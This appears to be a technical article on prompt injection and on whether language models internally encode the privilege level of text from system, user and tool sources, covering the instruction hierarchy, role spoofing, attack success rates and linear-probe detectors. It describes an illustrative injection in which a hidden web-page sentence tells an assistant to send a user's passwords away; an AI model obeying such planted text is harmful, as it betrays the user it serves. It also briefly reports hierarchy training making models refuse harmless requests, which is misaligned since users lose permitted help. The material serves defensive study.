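# Encoding trust and privilege levels in language model representations, and how well they withstand adversarial inputs

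## Why a language model needs to know whose words it is reading

A language model is a program that takes in a sequence of text and predicts what comes next. A company that builds an assistant on such a model writes standing instructions for it. A user then types a request, and the assistant fetches web pages, emails or files to help answer it. These texts differ in privilege level, which is how much authority the product's designers intend each to have. Usually the company's instructions outrank the user's request, which outranks whatever the assistant fetches. But the model receives everything as one sequence, in which a sentence from a web page is made of the same kind of tokens (words or pieces of words) as a sentence from the user.

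Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about home insulation. The page's owner has hidden a sentence in it, in white letters on a white background, that tells any AI system to look up the user's saved passwords and send them to an outside address. The assistant's software extracts all the page's text, including the hidden sentence, and passes it to the model. The attack succeeds if the model sends the passwords. This is a prompt injection, an attack that uses low-privilege text to get a model to follow instructions that such text has no authority to give.

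*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct injections, which an application's user types in, from indirect ones, which arrive in third-party material such as the insulation page. Indirect injections currently look harder to stop. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, direct attacks from OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. The figures come from separate tests, so they are only roughly comparable.

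### One stream of tokens

Before a model can process text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the result as a single continuous stream that holds the instructions, the user's queries, the retrieved pages and the model's own earlier reasoning. To keep these sources apart, developers train models on a chat format, a fixed layout that splits the stream into messages and gives each one a role.

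OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models use a published message format called harmony. Each message begins with a start marker (token 200006) and a header that names the role. A second marker (200008) separates the header from the content, and a third (200007) ends the message. These markers are special tokens, which are vocabulary entries used only as markers. The start marker and role name together form a role tag, which identifies the message as coming from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool.

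In the insulation example, the stream would begin with a system message containing basics such as the date. It would continue with a developer message containing the company's instructions, the user's request, the assistant's call to its browser, and a tool message. The tool message's header has the browser's name, and its content is the text of the page. The software then adds another start marker and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there. The hidden sentence is in the middle of the tool message, with nothing to separate it from the advice about insulation.

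An outsider cannot type a special token. If the page's owner types the characters that represent the start marker in the documentation, the tokenizer splits them into several ordinary tokens. Only the software that assembles the chat format can insert the marker itself, token 200006. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) compares the weakness this prevents to SQL injection, in which an attacker puts database commands into a field meant for data. The protection holds as long as the application encodes every piece of outside text as ordinary tokens.

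This protection covers only the token number. Characters that imitate a message boundary still reach the model as text. The role name in the header is also an ordinary token, so anyone can type "user". Software can tell a real boundary from a fake one without error by comparing token numbers, but whether a model makes the same distinction depends on what it has learned.

The application can identify the source of every token because its own code assembled the stream. It can therefore give each token a trust label, which is the privilege level of that source. Researchers can then compare the model's behaviour against a correct answer for every token, which is rare in the study of language models.

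### Who outranks whom

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy as a defense against prompt injection. They compared language models to operating systems, which run their own core in a protected "kernel mode" with full access to the machine and give ordinary programs fewer rights. In this analogy, language models were running every instruction in kernel mode, including those from a web page. Wallace and colleagues wanted models to give system messages the highest priority, user messages the next highest, and tool outputs the lowest. The analogy is limited because a computer's processor enforces the boundary, whereas a model learns a tendency to follow the hierarchy, and that tendency can fail on unfamiliar input.

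A model that never followed instructions from a lower level would be immune to injections but of little use, so the hierarchy lets it follow those that fit the higher-level instructions. If a company sets up a car-sales assistant and a user asks it to speak Spanish, the request fits the company's purpose and the model should comply. If the user tries to turn the assistant into a gardening adviser, the model should ignore the request, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed. For web browsing, the 2024 work made the cruder assumption that every instruction on a page is illegitimate.

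To teach the model to follow legitimate instructions, the researchers split compound requests, such as one for a poem of a certain length in a certain language, and placed the parts at different privilege levels. They trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the top level. For illegitimate instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-level text. To produce web examples, they trained a second model to plant instructions in search results, then trained the first to reply as if the planted text were absent. The training made GPT-3.5 Turbo much more robust, even against kinds of attack that were not in the data, but it also made the model sometimes refuse harmless requests.

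A later OpenAI paper states the ranking as a formal rule. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, order the roles as system, developer, user, tool, and go down the list. Let $B_{i-1}$ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions so far, and $C_i$ the set that the next role's instructions allow. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some reply lies in both sets,} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

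If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for the PIN, no reply satisfies both, so the rule discards the user's instruction. With the insulation page, one reply can satisfy both instructions by giving a good summary and also sending off the passwords. Taken literally, the rule would therefore allow the hidden command unless a higher-privilege message had forbidden it.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its public statement of how its models should behave, gives tool outputs and quoted text "no authority". The model should treat instructions in them as information unless someone higher up delegates authority to them. A programmer does this implicitly when asking a coding assistant to work in a project that has its own instruction file. The Model Spec also covers the case of a user who pastes in an article without noticing that it contains a planted request to search the user's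 mailbox. The model should ask before acting on that request, even though it arrived in the user's own message. A trust label records the channel through which text arrived, which does not always show who wrote it.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) similarly says that Claude should treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information. It ranks Anthropic above the businesses that deploy Claude, and those businesses above users, but adds that the order is not a strict hierarchy, since users have some entitlements that a business cannot remove. A single ranking of privilege levels is therefore a simplification, but it is adequate for web pages, which both companies rank lowest.

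Training has since moved from fixed examples to attacks generated during training. In the setup of Guo and colleagues, an attacking model receives a task with a high-priority instruction and drafts a low-priority message that conflicts with it. The attacker tests the draft on the current version of the model being trained and can revise it a fixed number of times. The defending model then answers the final draft, a short program checks whether the answer obeys the high-priority instruction, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes passing answers more likely. GPT-5-Mini's average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, but its win rate in chat against an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 71% to 66%.

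Anthropic also rewards Claude for resisting prompt injections that its researchers plant in simulated web pages. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that ordinary chat logs have a similar effect. Replies in these logs nearly always obey the system prompt, so even a model trained only to predict them learns to treat a message's role as a sign of which instructions to follow.

### Where a role could show up inside the model

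A model keeps no table of messages and senders. For each token it computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers, or vector, and it revises this vector in a series of steps called layers. Writing $h_t^{(\ell)}$ for the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$, each layer adds an update:

$$h_t^{(\ell+1)} = h_t^{(\ell)} + \Delta_t^{(\ell)}.$$

In the standard design, the first vector depends only on the token's number. The word "send" therefore starts with the same vector whether the user typed it or it appeared on the insulation page, and any difference in authority has to come from the surrounding tokens.

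Attention is the operation that brings it in. At each layer, token $t$ collects a weighted average of information from itself and the tokens before it,

$$a_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, W h_s,$$

where the weights $\alpha_{t,s}$ are positive and add up to one, and $W$ is a matrix that the model learned in training. (Real models run many such averages side by side.) A token on the web page could put nearly all its weight on the role name that follows the latest genuine start marker. Its hidden state would then carry a trace of "tool". Edelman and colleagues point out that two layers suffice for this. Training need not produce that mechanism, however, because in ordinary conversations tone and layout give the role away almost as well, and current models do misjudge who is speaking when those cues mislead.

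If hidden states carry the role, the simplest form it could take is a direction. A direction is a vector $u$ of length one, and the position of a hidden state along it is the single number

$$u \cdot h_t = u_1 h_{t,1} + u_2 h_{t,2} + \dots$$

Should user tokens reliably score high on this number and web tokens low, whatever their subject, then $u$ separates the two levels.

A linear probe is a small classifier that looks for such a direction. Researchers collect hidden states whose role they know, leave the model itself unchanged, and fit a vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

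$$P(\text{user} \mid h_t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h_t + b)}}$$

comes out near one for user tokens and near zero for the rest. Ye and colleagues fit a probe at every layer and have it divide the probability among five roles. The role that comes out on top is the token's perceived role, and it may differ from the role in the tag. A successful probe establishes that the information is there to read. The model may still make no use of it when it chooses its next word, so a probe on its own cannot tell anyone whether the passwords are safe.

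### Kinds of attacker, and how to keep score

The owner of the insulation page might use a static attack, copying a trick that has worked elsewhere without tailoring it to the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises the text against a particular defence, for instance by trying a wording, watching the response and changing the wording. A white-box attack is an adaptive attack that also uses the model's weights and its gradients, which show how a small change in the input would raise or lower the chance of success. Anyone can mount a white-box attack on a model with downloadable weights, but only the developer and those it gives access can do so directly on a closed model. White-box attacks are a particular concern for defences that rely on hidden states, because the attacker can optimise text against the probe as well as the model.

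Static tests can overstate how well a defence works. After the training that Guo and colleagues describe, GPT-5-Mini reached the ceiling of a static test of injections against agents, but when human testers adapted their attacks, it resisted them in 88.2% of cases, up from 63.8% before the training. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found a similar pattern for attempts to get past safety training, where most of the attacks that still succeeded were adaptive.

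The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. The rate depends on whether an attempt means a single try or a series of tries. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a benchmark of indirect injections. A single try against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeds 0.2% of the time, while an attacker with 15 tries succeeds 2.0% of the time. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, an attacker with 15 tries succeeds 20.0% of the time. If tries were independent, Opus 5's 0.2% rate would grow to about 3.0% over 15 tries. The lower observed figure suggests that the successes cluster in a few weak spots.

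The choice of attack matters even more. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, though if the scenarios are independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. Edelman and colleagues, using harmless tasks and text that imitates a user's message, succeeded against the same model more than 95% of the time. An attack success rate depends on the attacks tried as well as the defence, so a low rate may mean only that nobody has yet tried the right attack.

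Probes and other detectors need a different measure, because they output a score and leave it to the operator where to draw the line. The AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(\text{score}_{\text{positive}} > \text{score}_{\text{negative}}),$$

with ties counting half. Say a detector gives two injected passages scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean passages 0.5 and 0.1. Of the four possible pairs, three are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation 1.

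A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be practical. If it wrongly flags 1% of clean pages, a false positive rate of 1%, an assistant that reads a million clean pages a day would raise 10,000 false alarms daily. Edelman and colleagues therefore compare detectors by the share of attacks they catch at false positive rates between 0 and 1%.

The insulation page example raises two questions. The first is whether a model can represent a token's authority separately from its content, so that it gives the hidden sentence only the low authority of web text, however much the sentence sounds like a request from the user. The second is whether that separation holds up when an attacker optimises the sentence to defeat it.

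## What it means to represent trust separately from content

A model must meet four conditions to represent trust separately from content and act on it. It can meet some of them without the others, and a successful probe establishes only one.

### Four conditions

Let $c_t$ be the trust label of token $t$, for now either "trusted" or "untrusted", and let $h_t$ be its hidden state at some layer. The trust subspace has $r$ perpendicular directions of length one, which form the columns of a matrix $U$. Projecting the hidden state onto the subspace gives $r$ numbers,

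$$z_t = U^\top h_t,$$

or the single number $u \cdot h_t$ if there is only one direction $u$. A fixed rule, such as a threshold, then turns $z_t$ into a guess at the label. Call this guess the reading, $\hat c_t$.

The class is *decodable* if the reading matches the label on fresh, ordinary text, apart from a small error rate $\varepsilon$:

$$P(\hat c_t = c_t) \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

A probe that tells user messages from web pages may be detecting their subject matter rather than how far the model trusts them. Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, found that a linear classifier could separate scientific abstracts by subject almost perfectly in 11 models. Small samples can also mislead, because a linear classifier can nearly always separate two sets perfectly when there are fewer examples than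 dimensions. Saglam and colleagues dropped two subjects for this reason.

A probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong classes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes for black and white pieces were only 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" were 99% accurate.

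The reading is *invariant* if, within each class, content makes no difference to the projection:

$$p(z_t \mid c_t, x_t) = p(z_t \mid c_t),$$

where $x_t$ describes the content, for instance its topic or tone. Among web tokens, commands should have the same distribution of $z_t$ as recipes. It would be a mistake to ask for more and require that $z_t$ reveal nothing at all about tone. Suppose the two classes are equally common, and requests make up 80% of user tokens but 20% of web tokens. Someone who knows only the labels can then pick out the request tokens with an AUROC of 0.8, so any accurate trust reading will predict tone about as well. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved a linear version of this conflict while studying privacy in medical images. In terms of trust, when tone and label are associated, no representation that keeps a linear signal of the label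 can hide tone from linear classifiers both overall and within each class.

The model *uses* the class if changing the projection changes the reply $y$:

$$p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(z_t = a),\, h_t^{\perp}) \neq p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(z_t = b),\, h_t^{\perp}).$$

Here $a$ is a value typical of trusted text, $b$ is a value typical of untrusted text, and $h_t^{\perp}$ is the rest of the hidden state, which stays fixed. The "do" means that an experimenter sets the value directly. Changing a command's value from $b$ to $a$ should also make the model more likely to obey it.

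*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method for erasing a concept from hidden states. It compared the layers where probes best decode part of speech in the language model BERT with the layers where the model most relies on it. Erasing this information hurt BERT's predictions most at layer 11, although probes decode it best at earlier layers. *Refit the Probe* (2026) points out that deleting a single probe direction does not remove the information the probe read, so if the model's behavior doesn't change, the model may still be getting that information from elsewhere.

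Finally, the reading has *integrity* if text alone cannot change it. For any two texts $a$ and $a'$ of the same length that an attacker could place on the page,

$$\hat c_t(a) = \hat c_t(a').$$

Invariance concerns ordinary text, while integrity concerns the worst case. A reading could be invariant across a million normal pages and still flip on one strange string. Integrity can also hold without invariance, since tone might move user tokens between 0.5 and 0.9 but never push one across a threshold at zero. An axis on which every token has the same value is perfectly invariant and tamper-proof but carries no label. A model could also use an axis from which trust can't be decoded, for example by basing its replies on one that tracks politeness.

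Integrity is related to noninterference, an older idea in computer security, but is narrower. In *Formalization of security*, Barthe (2026) defines the basic integrity policy as a ban on flows from untrusted components to trusted ones. Applied to an assistant's whole reply, that policy would rule out summarising a web page, since a summary has to depend on the page. *AgentSecBench* (2026) therefore allows some influence and checks only whether a protected property still holds. The condition above protects the reading, while the rest of the hidden state can still carry the page's content.

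Even if attackers cannot alter a model's reading of an input's trust level, the model may still reveal the user's passwords. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) requires more than protecting this reading. An authenticated channel must determine whether an input is a command or data, the system must be able to check this before anything runs, and data must never trigger an operation reserved for commands. The third requirement concerns behaviour, so the trust reading must be protected from tampering, and the model must act on it without being swayed by anything else.

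### Orthogonal directions and independent readings

Trust and tone can be dependent even if the trust direction $u$ is orthogonal to the tone direction $v$, meaning that $u \cdot v = 0$, because independence depends on where the tokens lie in the space. If every user token sits at $(1, 1)$ on perpendicular trust and tone axes, and every web token at $(-1, -1)$, each coordinate determines the other. Orthogonality still matters for interventions because, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, a researcher can change one feature without changing the other only if their directions are orthogonal.

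The covariance of the two readings is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u \cdot h,\; v \cdot h) = u^\top \Sigma\, v,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Orthogonality guarantees that this is zero only if the hidden states vary equally in all directions. Otherwise, perpendicular directions can have correlated readings, and slanted directions can have uncorrelated ones.

Zero covariance is weaker than independence. *LEACE* proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same mean hidden state, which is the same as zero covariance between hidden state and label. If all web tokens are at 0 on some axis, half the user tokens are at $-1$ and the other half are at $+1$, then both means are 0. A linear probe on that axis does no better than a constant guess, but squaring the coordinate gives the label every time.

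Near-orthogonality is also expected by chance. Two random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the size of a hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B, typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.016. Lee and colleagues describe how this observation weakened earlier claims that unrelated concepts have specially arranged directions. There may also be no single trust direction to compare, because writing a feature into the hidden state and reading it out can involve different vectors. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that these two vectors can be almost perpendicular unless something limits their lengths.

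### How many dimensions the classes need

Two classes need one dimension, because the difference between their means is a single direction. The means of $k$ classes span at most $k - 1$ dimensions, and they span all $k - 1$ if the classes are equally far apart. Three such classes form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron. *Capsule Lens* (2026) cites evidence that models arrange categories as polytopes, the family that includes these shapes. The count is useful for erasing information from a representation. To remove information about 18 parts of speech, *LEACE* deleted 17 dimensions, whereas an older method deleted 360 and still left some of the information behind.

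A model can represent ordered trust classes along a single direction. For example, tool text could sit at 1, user text at 2 and system text at 3, with thresholds in between. *Permit* (2026) found something like this for access permissions, where stronger permissions shifted hidden states further along consistent directions. But it stated each permission in the system prompt, so the result doesn't show whether other text could produce the same shift.

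Representing trust as a position on a line takes only one dimension, but it discards information. If an attacker pushes a tool token up the scale, it looks first like user text and then like system text, and nothing marks it as fake. Roles also differ in ways unrelated to rank. For example, a model has to continue its own reasoning but answer a user. The five roles in Ye and colleagues' probes could therefore take up to four dimensions, only one of which needs to encode authority.

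The subspace need not pass through the origin either. *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of locating concepts with many members, such as animals or countries. Subspaces with an offset steered models more reliably than those through the origin, and most of the advantage came from the offset. Zero may therefore not be the right threshold for trust.

### A worked example in three dimensions

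In a toy model, hidden states have three coordinates, for trust, topic and tone. A positive trust coordinate means trusted and a negative one means untrusted. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) adds a learned vector for each token's source to the token's usual vector. The toy model follows this pattern, adding $(1, 0, 0)$ for a trusted label and $(-1, 0, 0)$ for an untrusted one.

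The word "loft" has the content vector $(0, 2, 0)$. On the web page it becomes $(-1, 2, 0)$, which correctly reads as untrusted. The attacker's word "send" has the content vector $(1.5, 0.5, 1)$, perhaps because requests mostly came from users during training. On the page it becomes

$$(1.5,\, 0.5,\, 1) + (-1,\, 0,\, 0) = (0.5,\, 0.5,\, 1),$$

and reads as trusted. The label did arrive. If the user had typed "send", its trust coordinate would have been 2.5, exactly 2 higher, and the same gap appears for every word. A researcher who compared identical text under the two labels would find a perfectly consistent trust direction, although the reading of the attacker's word is wrong.

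One remedy is a stronger label. At the input, the reading is right for every token once the label's contribution is larger than the largest trust component of any word in the vocabulary, which a developer can check by going through the list. The other remedy is to remove the trust component from every content vector $e$:

$$e' = e - (u \cdot e)\,u.$$

"Send" is now $(0, 0.5, 1)$ without a label and $(-1, 0.5, 1)$ with the untrusted label. Every labeled token has a trust coordinate of $+1$ or $-1$, and the label alone determines which. At the input, the trust class is decodable, invariant and tamper-proof.

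The next layer can undo this. Suppose it adds an update that copies tone onto the trust axis,

$$\Delta = 1.5\,(v \cdot h)\,u, \qquad v = (0, 0, 1).$$

"Send" has a tone of 1, so its trust coordinate rises by 1.5 and ends up where it was before the clean-up.

| State of "send" on the web page | Trust | Topic | Tone | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original content plus label | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | trusted |
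| Cleaned content plus label | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | untrusted |
| After the next layer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | trusted |

Training could easily produce a layer that infers a text's role from its tone, since tone is usually a good guide to the role. Attention could also make the layer's representation of trust depend on content, by copying a claim of authority from a neighbouring sentence.

Real models do rebuild information this way. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's early layers and trained new probes on the layers after it. These probes were only about 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than normal. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) had to delete a direction at all 80 layers of a model, because later layers can restore a direction deleted at an earlier one.

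A developer could also strip the trust component from every layer's update, so that the coordinate keeps the value set by the label. But "send" would still have its tone of 1, and a late layer could use tone to determine whether the model obeys. Appapogu and colleagues ask that a concept's subspace be exclusive, containing nothing else, and complete, leaving out nothing about the concept. Stripping the updates makes the trust axis exclusive but not complete, because the model can still encode a separate estimate of who is speaking outside that axis and act on it.

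### What privilege is not

"Trust" has several meanings that a probe might not distinguish. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) lists three: a person's willingness to rely on a system, the audited qualities sought in AI policy, and the formal relation between labelled subjects and objects in computer security. Privilege belongs with the third meaning.

Provenance is where a text came from. Two websites have different provenance but normally the same privilege. A project's instruction file may have authority in one deployment and none in another, even though its origin is the same. A trust label results from applying a policy to provenance, so a model could track sources accurately and still apply the wrong policy.

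Whether a source may give instructions is also separate from whether its claims are true. The insulation page may be right about how thick loft insulation should be, and a user who has it wrong is still entitled to ask for a summary. Shkolnikov built a pipeline around an unmodified Gemma 4 model. The pipeline removes commands from lower-trust sources but keeps their facts. In one example, a web page stated that the Sydney Opera House offers guided tours and also contained a planted command. The answer left out the command and credited the tours to "a web source". Across the tests, the pipeline raised the rate of such attributions from 0% to 92%.

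Models also seem to encode whether a writer comes across as sincere. *Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo, Churina and Jaidka, 2026) used 1,400 first-person accounts of purchases that readers had rated for trustworthiness, and trained a probe on each attention head of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best probes reached 66.5% accuracy for Llama, 61.8% for Qwen and 66.9% for Mistral. These signals are weak, especially since each figure is the best of hundreds of probes tested on about 280 accounts. If guessing gives 50%, luck alone could lift the best of that many to nearly 60%. Even a strong signal of this kind would be unsuitable for determining privilege, because a skilled attacker can sound sincere.

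The model's estimate of the user's honesty is also distinct from privilege level, because it concerns a person rather than a piece of text. In small open models, researchers have found a direction in the activations that represents how trustworthy the user appears. Steering along it makes the models more willing to comply without changing anyone's privilege level. A web page still has no authority and ranks below the user, even if the page's author is honest and the user has bad intentions.

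Privilege, truthfulness and honesty tend to go together in ordinary data, so the way to tell them apart is to test examples where they differ. Lee and colleagues list truthfulness and honesty among the features that researchers have found as directions in Llama 2 models. If a supposed privilege direction gives a true web page a higher score than a false user message, it probably represents truthfulness or honesty instead.

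### Pasted emails, saved notes and summaries

The definitions take the trust label as given, and in some cases it is unclear what the label should be.

Suppose a user pastes a stranger's email into the chat and asks for a reply. If the application labels every token of the message "user", a model that sensibly treats the email as less authoritative fails the decodability test, while a model that passes may obey the stranger. The label is at fault, and Shkolnikov describes finer levels that fix it by splitting the user's input into requests and data. The system carries out an action that the user requests but denies the same action when it appears in the pasted data. This works if the software can detect where the pasted text starts, for example because it comes as an attachment. If the user types and pastes into one box, the application has no reliable boundary to pass on, so the boundary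 has to be inferred from the text.

Suppose the user saved a note last month with the instruction "book aisle seats," and a tool now returns it. The user wrote the note, but it arrives as tool output. Promoting it because it sounds like the user or begins with the user's name would break integrity, since anyone able to write to the same storage could imitate those features. In Shkolnikov's system, text can rise to a higher level only with an authority token that arrives separately and that content cannot forge. The notes application could supply a token if it had recorded who was logged in. Without a token, the note remains information about what the user likes. The assistant can mention aisle seats or ask about them, though it will sometimes ask about something the user had already settled.

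The assistant's summary of an untrusted page is harder to label. By role, it is assistant text, and Zhang and colleagues place the model's own earlier tokens one level above the user's, whatever the model was reading when it produced them. If the summary repeats the command planted in the page, the command moves from the lowest level to one above the user. Security research usually avoids this by labeling a result according to the inputs that influenced it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal language for AI agents, guarantees that a result depends only on inputs that its label permits. Shkolnikov likewise gives anything derived from several inputs the lowest level among them, so the summary gets the same level as the web page.

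Applied strictly to hidden states, that rule would leave almost nothing trusted. Through attention, every later token can take in information from the page, including the tokens of the user's next message, which has the user's full authority. The label therefore has to depend on how the text was produced, not on everything that influenced its vector. This helps little with the assistant's own text, because the page was in the model's context for every word it wrote afterwards. For actions, Shkolnikov separates what chose the action from the material the action uses. If the user asks the assistant to email the summary to a colleague, the request authorises sending the email, and the summary is only its contents. A single trust label per token cannot record both that the assistant wrote the summary and that its substance came from the web. A model would need an extra class for derived text,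 or a second label.

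## Training a classifier to read the trust level

The application already has a trust label for every token, so a probe's training data needs no further labelling. But other properties of the text usually change along with the label, and the probe can learn to detect those instead.

### From tokens to a fitted probe

Ye and colleagues train the probe only on the content between role tags. They define a role tag as the whole sequence that a model's chat format requires to open or close a message, including role names and line breaks. These tokens differ from role to role, so a probe trained on them could identify the role without learning anything about how the tag affects the text it encloses.

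The next choice is which layer to probe. Ye and colleagues fit a separate probe at each layer and normally report results from the middle one. Edelman and colleagues avoid the choice by concatenating the hidden states from all layers. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, hold back a fifth of their training tasks to choose a layer. Most layers scored close to perfect on those tasks, so Kale and Vishwanath took the layer nearest the middle among those within 0.005 of the best score. For one of their six models, this rule lowered AUROC by 0.08 on unfamiliar applications, where early layers worked better.

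To collect the hidden states, the researcher runs each text through the model once, without generating anything, and saves the vector of each chosen token together with its role. Ye and colleagues use 250 passages of 1,024 tokens, each in five roles, which yields about 1.28 million labelled vectors per model.

To these they fit a multinomial logistic regression, which extends the two-class probe described earlier to any number of classes. Each role $r$ has its own weight vector $w_r$ and constant $b_r$, and the probability of a role is

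$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{\,w_r \cdot h + b_r}}{\sum_{q} e^{\,w_q \cdot h + b_q}},$$

where the sum runs over all the roles. The fitting procedure typically looks for the weights that minimise

$$-\sum_t \log P(r_t \mid h_t) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_r \lVert w_r \rVert^2 .$$

The first term is large when the probe gives a low probability to a token's correct role $r_t$. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to depend on chance patterns in the training set. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, and researchers usually choose it by trying a range of values.

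For any two roles, the odds depend only on the difference between their weight vectors:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{user} \mid h)}{P(\text{tool} \mid h)} = (w_{\text{user}} - w_{\text{tool}}) \cdot h + (b_{\text{user}} - b_{\text{tool}}).$$

The vector $w_{\text{user}} - w_{\text{tool}}$ is therefore the probe's candidate for the trust direction between those two levels.

The last step is to validate the probe. Ye and colleagues accept a probe only if it is accurate on neutral text kept out of training and can also identify the roles in real conversations, which it never trained on. In a chat about growing tomatoes, their probe for gpt-oss-20b gave the correct role an average probability of 85% on the model's reasoning tokens, 74% on the user's tokens and 96% on the assistant's. The conversation test rules out probes that depend on quirks of the artificial training data. It does not show whether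 a probe is responding to the tags or to the way people and models write, because both indicate the same role in a correctly tagged conversation.

### Why held-out accuracy cannot expose a shortcut

In ordinary chat logs, user tags contain mostly questions and requests, while tool tags contain web pages, tables and computer output. Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates, where the first depends on the role tag and the second on the writing style. User tokens are at $(1, 2)$ and tool tokens are at $(-1, -2)$. Logistic regression with the penalty above weights the coordinates in the ratio 1 to 2, because the two classes differ more in the style coordinate. With weights of 1 and 2, user tokens score 5 and tool tokens score −5, so the probe classifies every token correctly.

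A request hidden in a web page has the tag of a tool and the style of a user, which puts it at $(-1, 2)$. Its score is $-1 + 4 = 3$, so the probe classifies it as user text. A probe that used only the tag coordinate would have scored it −1 and correctly classified it as tool text, but the two probes can't be told apart using the chat logs.

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to test a classifier on held-out examples, meaning examples kept out of training. This catches a classifier that has memorised its training set, but it does not help here. Let $s$ be a shortcut, such as style, and let $f$ be a classifier that uses nothing else. Its accuracy is

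$$\sum_s P(s)\, P\big(y = f(s) \mid s\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct label. Only the joint distribution of shortcut and label appears in this formula, and a random split leaves that distribution the same in both halves. A shortcut that works in training will therefore work equally well in the test. To expose it, the researcher has to add examples in which the shortcut and the label disagree.

Mixing in a few such examples isn't enough, because AUROC averages over all pairs of positive and negative cases. If a share $\pi$ of the negatives have the same shortcut feature as the positives, then

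$$\text{AUROC} = (1 - \pi)\, A_{\text{other}} + \pi\, A_{\text{shared}},$$

where $A_{\text{shared}}$ is the probe's AUROC against those negatives alone and $A_{\text{other}}$ its AUROC against the rest. With $\pi$ at 2%, a probe that separates the other cases perfectly and merely guesses on these still scores 0.99. The difficult cases need a score of their own.

### The same text in five role tags

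Ye and colleagues remove the shortcut from the training data. They take passages from C4 and Dolma3, two large collections of text for training language models, and put each passage inside each of five tags: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. A paragraph about bridges appears five times, once with each label, so its subject and style can't help the classifier tell the labels apart. In the two-coordinate example, both classes would now contain the same styles in the same proportions, and the best weight on style would be zero.

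A probe could also use position to identify assistant text. Many models place their reasoning inside the assistant's message, before the answer, so assistant text always begins further from the start than text in other roles. To control for this, Ye and colleagues put random filler of varying length in the reasoning block before each assistant passage and prepend matching filler to passages in every other role. They discard the filler's hidden states.

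Controlling the training data this way determines what the probe can learn from, but it doesn't change how the model builds its hidden states. If a user-like style moves hidden states in the same direction as a real user tag, even a probe trained only on tags will respond to style. Ye and colleagues found this overlap, so their probes are better suited to studying role confusion than to recovering the true label.

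### Random tokens and the mismatch detector

Edelman and colleagues train their probe on text with no style. Their documents imitate conversations in the model's real chat format, including its special tokens, but the messages consist of tokens drawn at random from the ordinary vocabulary. The sequence of speakers is also random. After a user's message, an assistant reply and a tool call are equally likely, and a tool output follows each tool call. Message lengths vary around a median of 40 tokens. Each document supplies eight tokens from tool outputs and eight from user or assistant messages, and the probe learns to tell the two groups apart. The 86,650 documents yield about 1.39 million labelled vectors, close to the number Ye and colleagues used.

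Edelman and colleagues credit much of the improvement over earlier role probes to training on whole conversations instead of single messages, but they do not establish why this helps. One plausible reason is that a single message has only one role tag before its content, so a probe can succeed by reading any trace of that tag. In a conversation with a dozen messages, the probe has to find the trace of the most recent tag.

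The purpose of these probes is to catch role spoofing, in which text from a tool imitates a message from someone with more authority. Let $q_t$ be the probe's probability that token $t$ is not tool output. The detector flags a tool message $M$ if

$$\max_{t \in M} q_t > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that the operator sets. In other words, it raises an alarm when the perceived role of any token clearly differs from the role that the application knows to be correct. Edelman and colleagues chose the maximum because an attacker could lower an average by surrounding a planted request with harmless text. The drawback is that a long page gives a false alarm more chances to occur. If one clean token in 100,000 crossed the threshold, independently of the others, a page of 2,000 tokens would trigger an alarm about 2% of the time. For this reason, only a false-alarm rate per message is informative.

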